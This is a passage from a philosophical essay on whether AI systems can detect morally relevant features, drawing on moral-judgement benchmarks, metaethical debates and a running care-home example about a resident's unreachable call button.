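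To test the criteria, some of the experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios, trying to reason as well as they could. The essays averaged 0.53 out of 1 for one set of conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite conclusions. A set of 20 or more points that two experts compiled at leisure is a demanding standard for one essay, and even good human work left many criteria unmet. The models' scores therefore don't mean that models notice half of what a person would.

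The scores also depend on how much a model writes. The main results are based on the reasoning that models write before their final answers, and for some commercial models the team had only a summary of it. In several families the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones, and the team suspects this is because they spelled out more steps. Gemini's low scores could therefore reflect brief summaries as well as a failure to notice morally relevant features.

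Models' overall scores in *MOREBENCH* had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The comparison included only 14 models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that newer models are better at picking out morally relevant features because they are better at other things, such as mathematics.

### Cases on which people disagree

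Experts' criteria and assessors' votes each produce one standard, but people often disagree about what matters. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied how well models match the whole spread of opinion. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Shaw and colleagues used, with 51,776 judgements from readers, or about 32 per dilemma. They reworded the dilemmas to make it harder for a model to recognise the forum. Then they asked each model for a judgement on each dilemma as many times as people had given one, and calculated

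gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

If 55 per cent of readers accept an act and the model accepts it every time, the gap between them is 0.45. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25 across all the dilemmas. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. The gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34 where readers split almost evenly, often because a model gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

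Some of this increase is inevitable. A judge who consistently gives one answer will match a group that agrees and differ from one that is divided, even if she has noticed everything relevant and thought hard. A large gap means that a model is a poor guide to how opinion divides, but the model may still have detected every relevant feature.

The reasons that people and models gave are more relevant to detection. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but 35.2 per cent of the people's. Autonomy made up 22.3 per cent for the models and 5.5 per cent for people. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists, but the models relied much more heavily on the most common ones and mentioned others, such as inclusivity and the welfare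 of children, less often than people did.

The study compares a model with a group of 32 readers. Each reader may have cared about only two or three values, and the variety may come from putting them together. The study therefore doesn't show that a model considers fewer values than a person does, but it does suggest that replacing many readers with one model would narrow what gets noticed. If ten managers read the same logs, they might worry about ten different things, but running one model ten times would mostly produce the same few concerns. Mixing several models reduced the average gap only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22.

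Russo and colleagues also gave models a selection of the values that people tend to mention for each type of problem. This improved the models' agreement with people by 64 per cent on the team's measure. The models could evidently use considerations that they had not raised unprompted, so the narrowness may partly reflect what they raise by default. A care home could therefore ask a model about specific concerns, such as whether each resident could call for help, as well as asking what matters in general.

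### Noticing without being asked

In all of these studies, researchers gave the model a written case and asked a moral question about it, which is a strong hint to look for morally relevant features. Nobody tested whether a model would mention the call button, as a good nurse would, even when its task was only to summarise the night's logs for the morning shift or check their spelling.

All the cases in which models had to find morally relevant features contained a moral problem, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a model would find a problem where there is none. A study that included cases without a moral problem should also give them to people, since people who know they are in a study of moral judgement may start to see problems that are not there.

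The studies also left out most of what surrounds a real case. Shaw and colleagues used some photographs, but only as distractions. No model had to watch a video of room 14 and pick out the moment when the button went out of reach, or decide to look at the windowsill in the first place. People did not have to either, so we can learn little from their scores about how well a tired aide notices things at the end of a shift.

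No study followed a situation over months, but some morally relevant features are patterns that appear only across many entries. For example, Mrs Tanner's button might end up on the windowsill only on nights when one particular aide is working, or only after she has complained. Neither a person nor a model could discover that from Tuesday's entry alone.

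## Whether detection needs objective moral values

Studies that compare language models with people mostly use people's own judgements as the standard. A philosopher might object that if moral values are objective, a model that matches those judgements may share people's mistakes, and if they are not, there may be nothing for a model to detect. Either way, the makers of a detector seem to need to find out first what moral values are, which philosophers have debated since Plato. One reply is that the makers can leave that question undecided.

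### The argument for neutrality

The reply comes to roughly this:

1. Whether an act is wrong depends on features of the situation that people can describe, such as whether a resident can call for help.
2. Some standard determines which of these features count, and how.
3. A detector is reliable relative to a standard if it signals the features that count under that standard, and gives no signal when they are absent.
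4. People can check whether it does this without deciding what gives the standard its authority.
5. So a detector can support a moral judgement while it stays undecided whether moral values are objective.

Suppose the care company has a written rule that staff must never leave a resident who cannot get up by herself unless she has a working way to call for help or someone stays with her. Two inspectors test the company's detector by trying the call buttons in 500 rooms at night. One thinks the rule states an objective duty, while the other thinks it only records what people in this country happen to care about. They find 20 residents with no way to call, of whom the detector has flagged 17, so both inspectors will count three misses.

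Supervenience only partly supports the first premise, because it guarantees that wrongness depends on other facts but not that people can describe those facts. Even if moral terms are shapeless, however, people only need to describe what matters in the cases the detector will be used on.

The step to the conclusion is less secure, because the inspectors have shown only that if the rule is a good one, a flag is evidence that someone did wrong. A detector built for a silly rule, such as one against drawing the curtains after eight, might pass the same test with no misses. Before anyone can treat a flag as evidence of wrongdoing, somebody needs a good reason to accept the rule. People are justified in believing that 5 + 7 = 12, although most have no opinion on whether numbers exist. It is less clear that they can be justified in accepting a moral rule without an opinion on whether objective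 moral values exist.

### Colour meters and the standard observer

Colour provides a working example of neutral detection. A paint factory can check its batches with a meter that shines light on a sample and measures what fraction comes back at each wavelength. The meter then calculates three numbers. Apart from a scaling factor, the first is

X = Σ L(λ) R(λ) x(λ)

where L(λ) is the strength of a standard light at wavelength λ, R(λ) is the fraction that the paint reflects, and x(λ) is a weight based on human vision. The other two numbers use different weights. If two samples have the same three numbers, they should look alike in that light to the "standard observer".

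This observer is an average of colour matches made by 17 people. In the 1920s, W. David Wright and John Guild had them adjust a mixture of three coloured lights until it matched a light of a single wavelength. The International Commission on Illumination combined the results into a set of weights in 1931. The factory can use its meter even though philosophers still disagree about what colours are. Some identify red with a way of reflecting light, some with a tendency to look red to people, and some think that nothing is really coloured.

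McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, made the comparison between colours and values famous. He used it to argue against J. L. Mackie, an error theorist who thought that people experience values as part of the world and are mistaken, because anything that called for action by itself would be too strange to exist. McDowell replied that a property can involve human responses and still be there to perceive. De Mesel (2016), in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, quotes his central point, that whether an object is such as to look red does not depend on whether it actually looks red to anyone on a given occasion. For example, a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. Someone who argues for neutrality needs less from the comparison, only that an instrument can work while the philosophical dispute continues.

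Disagreement is a problem even for this more modest comparison. People with normal colour vision make very similar matches, and people without it usually know that they lack it. De Mesel notes that a colour-blind person, asked whether he can't see that something is red, will typically answer that he can't, whereas a morally blind person, asked whether he can't see that something is good, will answer that it isn't good. We can also describe good conditions for judging colour without saying which things have which colours. Crispin Wright suggests the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, out of shadow. For judging the aide, the best anyone can do is ask for a fair-minded person who knows everything relevant, and deciding who is fair-minded and what is relevant takes moral judgement.

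So choosing a standard observer for morality is itself a moral choice. The two inspectors can still count misses because the company has chosen a rule for them, but no moral equivalent of the 1931 commission could have chosen that rule for everyone.

Authority is a bigger difference. If a meter classifies a door as red, nobody has to repaint it. If the aide did wrong, she had a reason to act differently, apparently whether or not she cared. McDowell himself makes a similar point in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), where he writes that colours merely elicit responses, whereas values merit them. *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) states the proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. If 90 out of 100 people disapprove when they read about the call button, that shows what response the aide's act elicits.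 Whether the act merits their disapproval depends on things like whether the button worked. Engineers calibrate colour meters to people's actual responses, so on McDowell's view a moral detector calibrated the same way would measure the wrong thing.

Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* raises a further difficulty. A coat of paint changes a thing's colour by changing how it looks. If values were like colours, people should be able to change them by changing how things appear. If an aide describes her act as "tidied bedside area", readers of the log will disapprove of it less, but the act is no better. McDowell can answer that disapproval has to be merited, and that the responses of misled people don't show whether it is. The makers of a detector that predicts readers' responses cannot give this answer.

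De Mesel thinks seeing emotion in a face is a better comparison than seeing colour, because it improves with experience and because people can try to see a tearful face as a happy one. That seems right about perception, but the comparison doesn't help much with checking a detector, since a tester can ask the person with the tearful face how she feels.

### What there would be to detect

A detector might output "she cannot reach the button", "most of our nurses would condemn this" or "the aide did wrong". The first two can be correct whether or not there are objective moral values. Metaethical views differ on what, if anything, would make the third correct.

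Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the example of the view that being good is just being conducive to social cooperation. If something like that were true of wrongness, a machine could detect wrongness itself, and its makers would not need to know which natural property it was. People picked out water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that goodness cannot be a natural property, because it always makes sense to ask whether a thing with that property is really good, and the question would be silly if goodness were that property. But it also made sense to ask whether water was H₂O, so Moore's argument does not rule out a detector of wrongness. It would be hard to know that one had built such a detector, however, because naturalists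 disagree about which property to look for.

Non-naturalist realists hold that wrongness is a fact over and above all the natural facts. A detector that takes in words or pixels can respond only to the natural features that accompany wrongness. Because moral facts supervene on natural ones, those features could in principle be a perfect guide, and the verdict "the aide did wrong" could be plainly true. It is harder for non-naturalists to explain why anybody's verdicts would be reliable. Evolution may have shaped people's moral beliefs without any influence from non-natural facts, and a detector trained on those beliefs would have the same problem. Naturalists can explain reliability more easily. If goodness is what promotes cooperation, then goodness itself may have helped to shape what people believe about it.

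Response-dependence comes closest to the case of the colour meter. If an act is wrong when suitable people in suitable conditions would disapprove of it, then a system that predicts their disapproval detects wrongness, and its verdicts can be correct. This depends on who counts as suitable, and nobody has argued that Delphi's crowdworkers do. It also matters whether the responses are those of people as they are now or of whoever is alive at the time. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that both readings create difficulties for McDowell, who defends only the first. On that reading, if everyone became callous, leaving Mrs Tanner without her button would still be wrong, and a detector trained before the change might reveal the decline. But freezing today's labels for this purpose would be a mistake, because McDowell has in mind people's capacity to recognise values,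 and he calls their present conception of those values a work in progress.

A constructivist could want a detector that finds breaches of the principles that follow from people's own beliefs and choices. Its verdicts could be correct and still surprise those people. For example, staff who all accept that residents must be able to summon help may never have noticed that they break this principle every time they clear a bedside table. A detector that had learned only to predict the staff's reactions would miss these breaches too.

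Expressivists think that the nurse who calls the act wrong is expressing an attitude. A machine without attitudes expresses nothing when it outputs "wrong", though the nurse may adopt the word to express an attitude of her own. On older versions of expressivism, neither the nurse nor the machine has produced anything true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* notes a problem for those versions, which is that no particular emotion seems to go with the sentence "Eating meat is not morally wrong." An output of "it's okay" raises the same problem. Simon Blackburn and other *quasi-realists* try to show that expressivists can call moral judgements true, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes that they still deny that moral facts explain anything. A quasi-realist manager can call the detector's verdict correct, but in doing so she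 is condemning the act herself.

If error theory is true, nothing is morally wrong. A detector would be mistaken whenever it returned "wrong", and a program that never returned "wrong" would have a perfect record, even on a night when Mrs Tanner fell and could not call anyone. Flags about the button itself would still be accurate, and useful to anyone who wanted residents to be safe.

The neutrality argument is limited because detection can support a moral judgement only if evidence can make such judgements more likely to be true. Error theorists and the older expressivists deny that it can. They could accept only the weaker conclusion that a flag supports the claim that the aide broke a certain rule.

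### The burning cat and the training data

One might try to settle whether there are moral facts by asking whether they are needed to explain anything. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, doubts that they are. A passer-by who sees youths set fire to a cat thinks at once that this is wrong. Harman accepts this as an observation, because a physicist's observations also depend on what he has learned. But when the physicist sees a vapour trail and thinks "There goes a proton", the best explanation of his thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If his training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence of one. The burning cat and the passer-by's moral upbringing seem enough to explain his thought, whether or not burning the cat really is wrong.

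Audi's point that the property of being Rosaria doesn't act on anyone's eyes is only a partial answer, since her presence at the airport still helps to explain why he recognises her. Harman considers a similar comparison with numbers, which don't act on anyone's eyes either. Scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly, but he finds no such role for ethics. He also thinks that colours are more useful in explanations than values are. Scientists may one day explain how things look using only surfaces, light and eyes, but people will still say that a cloth looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, since that is much simpler. Harman sees no point, even in practice, in explaining someone's moral reaction by what is actually right or wrong.

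A machine's output can be explained in the same way, and its training is easier to inspect than a person's upbringing. If Delphi returns "it's wrong" for burning a cat, it does so because crowdworkers condemned cruelty to animals and training adjusted its weights to match their labels, and this explanation doesn't need to assume that burning cats is wrong.

Morally relevant features, however, pass Harman's test. A detector flagged the entry about room 14 because the aide put the button on the windowsill, someone wrote this down, and training had made the detector respond to such sentences. The button's position is part of that explanation, just as the proton is part of the physicist's. So even if Harman is right, a flag can be evidence that Mrs Tanner could not reach her button. His challenge applies to anyone who also treats a machine's verdict as evidence of a moral fact.

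Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain any particular observation, but they are legitimate because people can define them exactly in terms of facts about individual Americans. It might be possible to define moral facts similarly, in terms of facts about interests, roles and functions, though nobody can yet say very precisely how. Or perhaps moral judgements serve to express feelings, in which case there is no more reason to expect them to explain observations than to expect the word "Alas!" to do so.

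Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that moral facts explain a good deal. His test, as set out in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, is that if a fact is completely irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened without it. For the youths not to have been doing wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and the passer-by would then probably not have condemned them. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) quotes a historical example. Slavery was a very old institution and existed throughout the New World, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon explains this partly by a moral fact, that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin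 America.

Harman might object that this changes too much, and ask instead what would have happened if the youths had burned the cat exactly as they did but it had not been wrong. The passer-by would presumably have condemned them anyway. Sturgeon accepts this, but points out that in such a case people's basic moral assumptions would be wildly mistaken. A physicist whose basic theory was wildly mistaken would also go on "seeing" protons that weren't there, so the test gives no special reason to doubt ethics.

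Testers can apply Sturgeon's version of the test to a detector by considering whether it would still have flagged the entry if the aide had done nothing wrong. The answer depends on why she would have been innocent. If she had hung the button on the bed rail, the log would have been different and the detector would not have flagged it. If the button had been broken and the log had not mentioned it, the detector would have flagged the entry anyway. The detector's flags therefore vary with wrongness only when the log records the facts that determine whether she did wrong. The MIT notes describe a person who hates children and would condemn them whatever they did, so the wrongness of what they are doing does not help explain his judgement. Wrongness would likewise do little to explain the flags of a detector that had learned to respond to "lights out".

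Passing the test does not prove that wrongness explains anything. If no storm had been coming, the barometer would not have fallen, but low pressure caused both. Someone on Harman's side could say that cruelty similarly causes the passer-by's judgement and makes the act wrong, while the wrongness itself has no effect. (*Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the limits of the test and defends moral explanations on other grounds.) Sturgeon thinks the cruelty and the wrongness cannot be separated like this, which brings the dispute back to whether moral facts are natural facts. The inspectors can change the entries and count the flags without settling that dispute.

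### Choosing between standards

Suppose Mrs Tanner had asked the aide to take the button away because its light kept her awake. Under a rule that puts safety first, the aide should have refused, or at least covered the light, but a rule that puts residents' own wishes first supports what she did. The company could build a verdict detector for each rule. Both detectors could use the same features and each match its own rule in 99 out of 100 test cases, yet they would give opposite verdicts on this one. Further testing of either detector could not show which rule to adopt.

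Establishing that moral values are objective would not help to choose between the two rules, because two realists could each defend a different rule, convinced that the moral facts supported it. In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin (2011) holds that grand metaphysical theories about what the universe contains are irrelevant to such questions, which people can settle only with ethical or moral reasons. If he is right, the managers should argue about sleep, safety and who gets to decide.

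Anyone who uses Dworkin to defend neutrality about error theory faces a problem, because he also thinks that a sceptic about morality has to rely on moral claims of her own. An error theorist who says that nothing is wrong seems to imply that the aide did nothing wrong, and Mrs Tanner's family would certainly take it that way. If this is a moral verdict, nobody can condemn the aide while remaining neutral about error theory.

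### Errors that everyone shares

In a hypothetical slave-trading port in 1700, a merchant trains a detector on the judgements of his fellow citizens. They label it wrong for a captain to cheat his partner, but not for a planter to sell a woman away from her children. The detector matches 97 per cent of the labels on new cases. If it occasionally flags such a sale, the merchant counts the flag as a mistake and retrains it. Retraining improves the detector by his standard, but makes it less likely to flag these sales, which are the worst thing happening in the town.

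The comparison with colour is most misleading here. De Mesel quotes Blackburn's remark that if everything blue came to look red to everyone, there would no longer be any blue things. (Some philosophers who study colour disagree.) But if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would still be wrong, and people would have become worse. De Mesel gives slavery as a reason not to treat the typical person as the standard observer in ethics.

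In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks sees the same danger in current systems. He notes that collective preferences have at times kept people in subservient roles because of their gender or race, and he warns that training machines to predict human moral judgements risks "calcifying moral thought". He thinks evil preferences should be given no weight even if everybody shares them, and that we must always be able to ask whether it is right to follow a given standard. This is easy to accept about any particular standard, but anyone who asks the question has to answer it using moral beliefs that may contain the same error as the standard.

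A detector of features might have served the merchant's town better than a detector of verdicts. If its labels had recorded only whether someone was in chains, in pain or separated from her children, it would have flagged the sale. The merchant would still have had to decide that these features counted against the sale, and he might never have thought of labelling them. He could also have tested the verdict detector for invariance by replacing the enslaved woman with a merchant's wife. The output would have changed, showing that it depended on the woman's status. But he would probably have replied that status was morally relevant and that the detector had therefore passed. Somebody would then have had to argue with him about whether status was morally relevant.

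People who say that everyone shared an error have often left someone out. None of the citizens who supplied the labels had been sold into slavery. Labels from enslaved people would have revealed strong disagreement, and collecting them would not have required a view on whether values are objective. Asking residents as well as staff would similarly reduce the company's risk of a shared error, but would not remove it. Residents may have grown used to poor treatment, and no detector fitted to opinion can reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

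Realists can easily explain the merchant's mistake by saying that he had the moral facts wrong. Some other views can explain it too. A constructivist might argue that the merchant's own beliefs about families and consent already condemned the trade, and a defender of response-dependence can deny that people who profited from the trade were suitable judges of it. A quasi-realist can condemn his attitudes by her own standards. Error theorists and the older expressivists have to say that "slavery is wrong" is no truer than "slavery is right", though the expressivists can still condemn slavery. But believing that there is a fact about slavery would not have given the merchant a way to detect it. Many slave owners believed in objective morality and thought that it permitted slavery.

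### Metaethics as a fulcrum

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, take the opposing view, that what the makers of a moral AI can aim for depends greatly on their metaethics. A realist can hope to build a "moral microscope" that reveals moral facts people cannot make out unaided. Such a machine might, for example, be free of people's tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. Frank and Klincewicz argue that this hope is completely misguided for an antirealist, who holds that there are no objective moral facts to reveal. The antirealist can only build a model that predicts people's judgements, flaws included, much as a weather model forecasts the weather.

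This could affect what the company does. Suppose its detector keeps flagging aides who draw the curtains without asking, and nobody on the staff thinks this is wrong. Someone who wanted the detector to predict people's judgements would treat the flags as mistakes and retrain it, but someone who wanted it to find wrongs that people miss would have to consider whether the flags were right. The neutrality argument does not cover this choice, because it assumes somebody has already picked a standard.

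The contrast is less sharp than the two images suggest. Frank and Klincewicz accept that forecasting people's judgements is compatible with every metaethical position. They also concede that people could check a moral microscope only by comparing its answers with their other values, principles and judgements about cases, which antirealists can also do. A constructivist manager would also want to investigate the curtains, because the residents might mind them and the staff's own principles about privacy might count against them. Frank and Klincewicz divide the field into realists and antirealists for simplicity, but this hides views on which values depend on people and people can still make discoveries about them.

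Frank and Klincewicz are more persuasive about machines that make moral judgements of their own. An engineer who wants to build one has to decide what a moral judgement is. According to *internalists*, someone who calls an act wrong but feels no inclination to avoid it has not made a genuine moral judgement, so the machine would need some form of motivation. *Externalists* deny this, and a machine that fits their view is easier to build. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the least demanding machine to build would make judgements that resemble beliefs but need not motivate it or match any moral reality. That comes close to *fictionalism*, an error theorist's proposal that people should go on using moral language for its practical benefits. They add that a metaethical view is not correct just because it is easy to implement. The company can avoid these questions if it only wants flags for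 a manager to read, because the manager then makes the moral judgements.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, thinks that current "AI ethics" raises few new metaethical questions because the ethics in it belongs to the designers. Lu thinks this would change if a system could derive its own moral principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when they conflicted. Lu compares this with the difference between Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 using brute-force search and human-supplied rules, and AlphaGo, which found strategies that professional Go players went on to study. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the professionals could tell a good new idea from a mistake. There would be no comparable test if a machine rejected a moral judgement that everyone shared, so people would have to examine its cases and reasons to decide whether it had understood something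 they had missed or made a mistake.

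## What must be added to detection to reach a justified judgement

Even if the care company has agreed on a standard of care and its detector finds every morally relevant feature in a log, the manager still has to decide whether the aide did wrong. Two managers could reach opposite verdicts from the same complete list of features.

### From a list of features to a verdict

Suppose the full story of room 14 is as follows. On Monday night Mrs Tanner was lonely and rang 30 times, so the only aide on duty was late in reaching a man down the corridor who had fallen. On Tuesday the same aide moved the button to the windowsill without asking, and then looked in every half hour. A perfect detector could list these features:

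- Mrs Tanner could not call for help.
- The aide looked in on her every half hour.
- Mrs Tanner's calls had delayed help for a man who had fallen.
- Nobody asked Mrs Tanner about moving the button or told her why.
- She was lonely.

Two experienced nurses might accept the whole list and still disagree. One might think the aide did wrong, because nobody may take away a bedridden woman's only means of calling for help. The other might think the aide made the best of an understaffed night, and blame the company.

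*Discerning What Matters* divides the rest of the work into weighing the features, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall conclusion and noticing what information is missing. Its experiments record the weighing by dividing 100 points among the features, which is convenient but can hide how the features depend on each other. For example, the half-hourly visits deserve many points if Mrs Tanner can't ring that night, but hardly any if she can.

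The reasons matter because a feature can be morally relevant for more than one reason. Losing the button might be bad because Mrs Tanner could need help in the night, or because it was hers to use and the aide took it from her. The half-hourly visits resolve most of the first problem but don't address the second. Two nurses who gave the lost button the same number of points could therefore disagree once they heard about the visits.

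Features cannot always be combined by adding them up. If the button was broken, that fact cancels the complaint about moving it rather than outweighing it. Other facts, such as the aide being at the end of a double shift, may reduce her blame without making what she did more acceptable. Philosophers call this an excuse, and distinguish it from a justification, which would make the act permissible. A list that marked each feature only "for" or "against" would lose this distinction.

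The last step is to ask what the list leaves out. Under the *MOREBENCH* instructions, experts check that an answer states any assumptions it needs and makes no unwarranted ones, for instance about people's motives. The instructions also call for "defeaters", facts that would overturn the conclusion. An answer may give one conclusion if the button worked and another if it didn't.

A missing fact can matter more than any improvement to the detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers look into 100 nights on which a resident could not reach her button. On 25 of them, someone was replacing a broken button. On another 15, a nurse sat with the resident all night. On the other 60, the aide had no good reason for leaving the button out of reach. A perfect detector of unreachable buttons would be right about all 100 nights, but a manager who took each flag to mean "the aide did wrong" would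 be right about only 60. If she also asked whether the button worked, she could set aside 25 nights and be right about 60 of the remaining 75, or 80 per cent. If she then asked whether anyone had stayed in the room, she could set aside the other 15.

### Predicting a judgement and deriving one

A program could skip all these steps and simply predict what people would conclude. Aidan Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, distinguish this from the harder task of working out a judgement. They call the first task the *moral value problem*, and define it as predicting

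P(j | q, π)

The first task concerns the probability that a judgement j on a moral question q would come from a population π, such as the nurses employed by a company. The second task is the *moral norm problem*, in which the program receives a question q and a moral theory T and must produce a judgement j with a justification r. The justification must be a valid derivation of j from T's principles, applied to the morally relevant features of q.

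Suppose 80 of 100 nurses would condemn the aide who moved the button after Monday's 30 calls. A program that predicts that 80 per cent would condemn her has solved the value problem for this question, but its output includes no reason for condemning her.

Suppose a second program works from the principle that staff should do whatever makes it least likely that any resident will wait too long for urgent help. If the button stays within reach, Mrs Tanner's calls create a 4 per cent chance that somebody else will wait too long. Moving the button reduces that chance to 1 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance that she will wait too long herself. Since the total of 2 per cent is less than 4, the program concludes that the aide acted permissibly. Its derivation is valid, but 80 of the 100 nurses disagree with its conclusion. A third program works from the principle that nobody may remove a resident's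 means of calling for help without her consent. It reaches the same verdict as the majority, perhaps for a reason few of those nurses had in mind.

So success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. The program could still succeed at both, and would if all the nurses reasoned carefully from the theory it used.

Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often measure the first ability but claim to have measured the second. Many tests rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which describes what people care about but not how they should weigh it. A high score for care indicates that a model treats harm as important. A utilitarian, who adds up the harm to everyone affected, and a Kantian, who refuses to use one person merely as a means to help others even when doing so would reduce the total harm, both treat harm as important, but they could give opposite verdicts on the aide. Even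 tests that examine a model's reasoning may give credit for mentioning a consideration that didn't affect the conclusion.

A valid derivation is not enough for a justified judgement either, because the judgement inherits any flaws in the theory, and somebody has to choose the theory. A derivation may not even be necessary. An experienced nurse who explains why the missing consent matters here, and what would have made it matter less, seems to have justified her judgement without deriving it from a theory. Her explanation would not count as a justification under the norm problem as defined, and particularists would think that a mistake.

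Both the program with a theory and the nurse without one need to find the relevant features first. Kierans and colleagues claim that current approaches offer no general method for doing this. They discuss work by Joseph Kwon and colleagues (2024), who prompted language models to extract the important features from variations of a scenario. Kierans and colleagues think this works in controlled settings but does not carry over to new situations. A theory could help, since the principle about waiting times directs attention to delays, and the principle about consent directs it to what Mrs Tanner agreed to. But a detector built for one theory may leave out facts that someone with another theory would need.

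*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* points out that using one language model to grade another's list of features is circular, because the grader needs the ability that the test is meant to measure. Invariance tests avoid this by checking whether the list stays stable under irrelevant changes, which requires no such grader. However, they don't identify which features belong on the list.

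The claim that no general method exists means nobody has a procedure that guarantees a complete list of the morally relevant features of any story. Current language models can often give a good list when asked, but a list from a model or a person may still be incomplete. This is a reason to keep looking for missing facts after reading any list.

### Values outside morality

Even a complete list of moral considerations might be too narrow. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2024 that developers who want machines to respond to values nearly always start with moral values, whether they write rules, train on labelled examples or use people's ratings of a model's answers. He calls this strategy "Morality First" and thinks it depends on three doubtful assumptions.

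One assumption is that moral values are more important than others. Sharadin replies that a slightly disrespectful act may be the right choice if it greatly improves someone's life. Another is that the methods that work for moral values will also work for the rest. He doubts this because different values depend on different features of the world, and a system that can pick out one set of features may be unable to pick out another. (An instrument that measures temperature does not thereby measure air pressure.)

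The third assumption is that values mostly interact by outweighing one another. If they did, developers could teach a machine each kind of value separately and then teach it to balance them. But a cruel joke can be funnier when its target is an awful person and less funny when the target is someone everyone loves. A moral fact can therefore change how funny a joke is, as well as compete with its funniness. A machine that had learned only about cruelty would lack some of what it needs to judge jokes, and might even misjudge the cruelty.

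Something similar could happen in the care home. Suppose Mrs Tanner likes to knit in the evening by the window, where the call-button cord doesn't reach. A detector trained only on "neglect" and "not neglect" would flag every evening she spends there. The staff might respond by keeping her in bed, where she would be safe but miserable. Testing the detector on more neglect labels would not reveal the problem, because the labels don't record anything about knitting.

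One could object that Mrs Tanner's enjoyment is itself a moral consideration, since caring for her properly includes letting her do things she likes. On this broad view of morality, the developers could put morality first, and their mistake was to label only neglect. Sharadin argues that many philosophers take the inseparability of values seriously and that developers who ignore it are taking a risk, but he does not claim to have shown that values are inseparable. The risk is probably greater for a detector trained only on moral labels than for a general language model, whose training text covers knitting and loneliness as well as neglect.

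He also argues that a machine could correctly detect every value in a situation without settling what to do. Someone can know that a joke is funny, hurtful and politically useful, and still not know whether to tell it. Developers have to balance these values on their users' behalf or let the users do it. In the company's case, someone has to say how much risk an evening by the window is worth, and Mrs Tanner is the obvious person to ask.

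Sharadin has a separate worry about training on people's ratings. He contrasts a scale that measures what things weigh with a system that can be brought to hold any opinion about their weight. A system trained on ratings is like the second, because it learns whatever its raters think about morality, whether or not they are right. A bathroom scale also needs calibrating, but even if a bad technician sets it to read five kilos too low, its reading still depends on who steps on it. A detector of unreachable buttons is like the scale, since its output depends on the button's position and an inspector can check the result. There is no agreed standard for checking verdicts, as there is for checking a scale with a known weight.

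### A good record without understanding

A system that has learned its raters' opinions may give the right answers without grasping what makes them right. Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, says in UAB Reporter (2026) that people who talk of models' "moral expertise" presume an ability that nobody yet has tests for.

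The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. A model may be reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training text, and the output can look the same. That text includes most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have invented, along with the published discussions of them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases, written so that a familiar answer will be wrong. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation that can have appeared in few models' training text.

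They also want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A third difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. The company's system could then excuse one aide by adding up the consequences and condemn another for breaking a rule, when both had done the same thing.

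May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks that future ones might. Cosmos Institute is more impressed. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, it holds that today's models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and appear to have the moral perception that once seemed far out of reach. It invites doubters to put their own dilemmas to one of the best models. This is worth doing, and many people will be surprised by how much the model notices. But such a conversation tests performance, and a good imitation of moral competence would pass.

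Someone who only wants a reliable detector might reply that understanding doesn't matter. People rightly trust smoke alarms with their lives, although smoke alarms understand nothing. If the detector has found 90 per cent of unreachable buttons for two years, the company has a good reason to keep using it.

A record supports predictions only about cases like those in the record. Suppose the company replaces its call buttons with pendants that residents wear round their necks, and an aide writes that she "hung the pendant on the door hook". A detector that had been responding to phrases like "button" and "out of reach" would miss this, and nobody could have predicted the failure from its two good years. A detector that responded to whether the resident could call for help would flag the entry. This is why Haas and colleagues consider competence likely to be the best evidence that a system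 will perform reliably at scale.

Smaller changes than new equipment can also affect results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements are unsound. The models are now old, but the lesson about records still applies, since a score obtained with one format may not hold for another.

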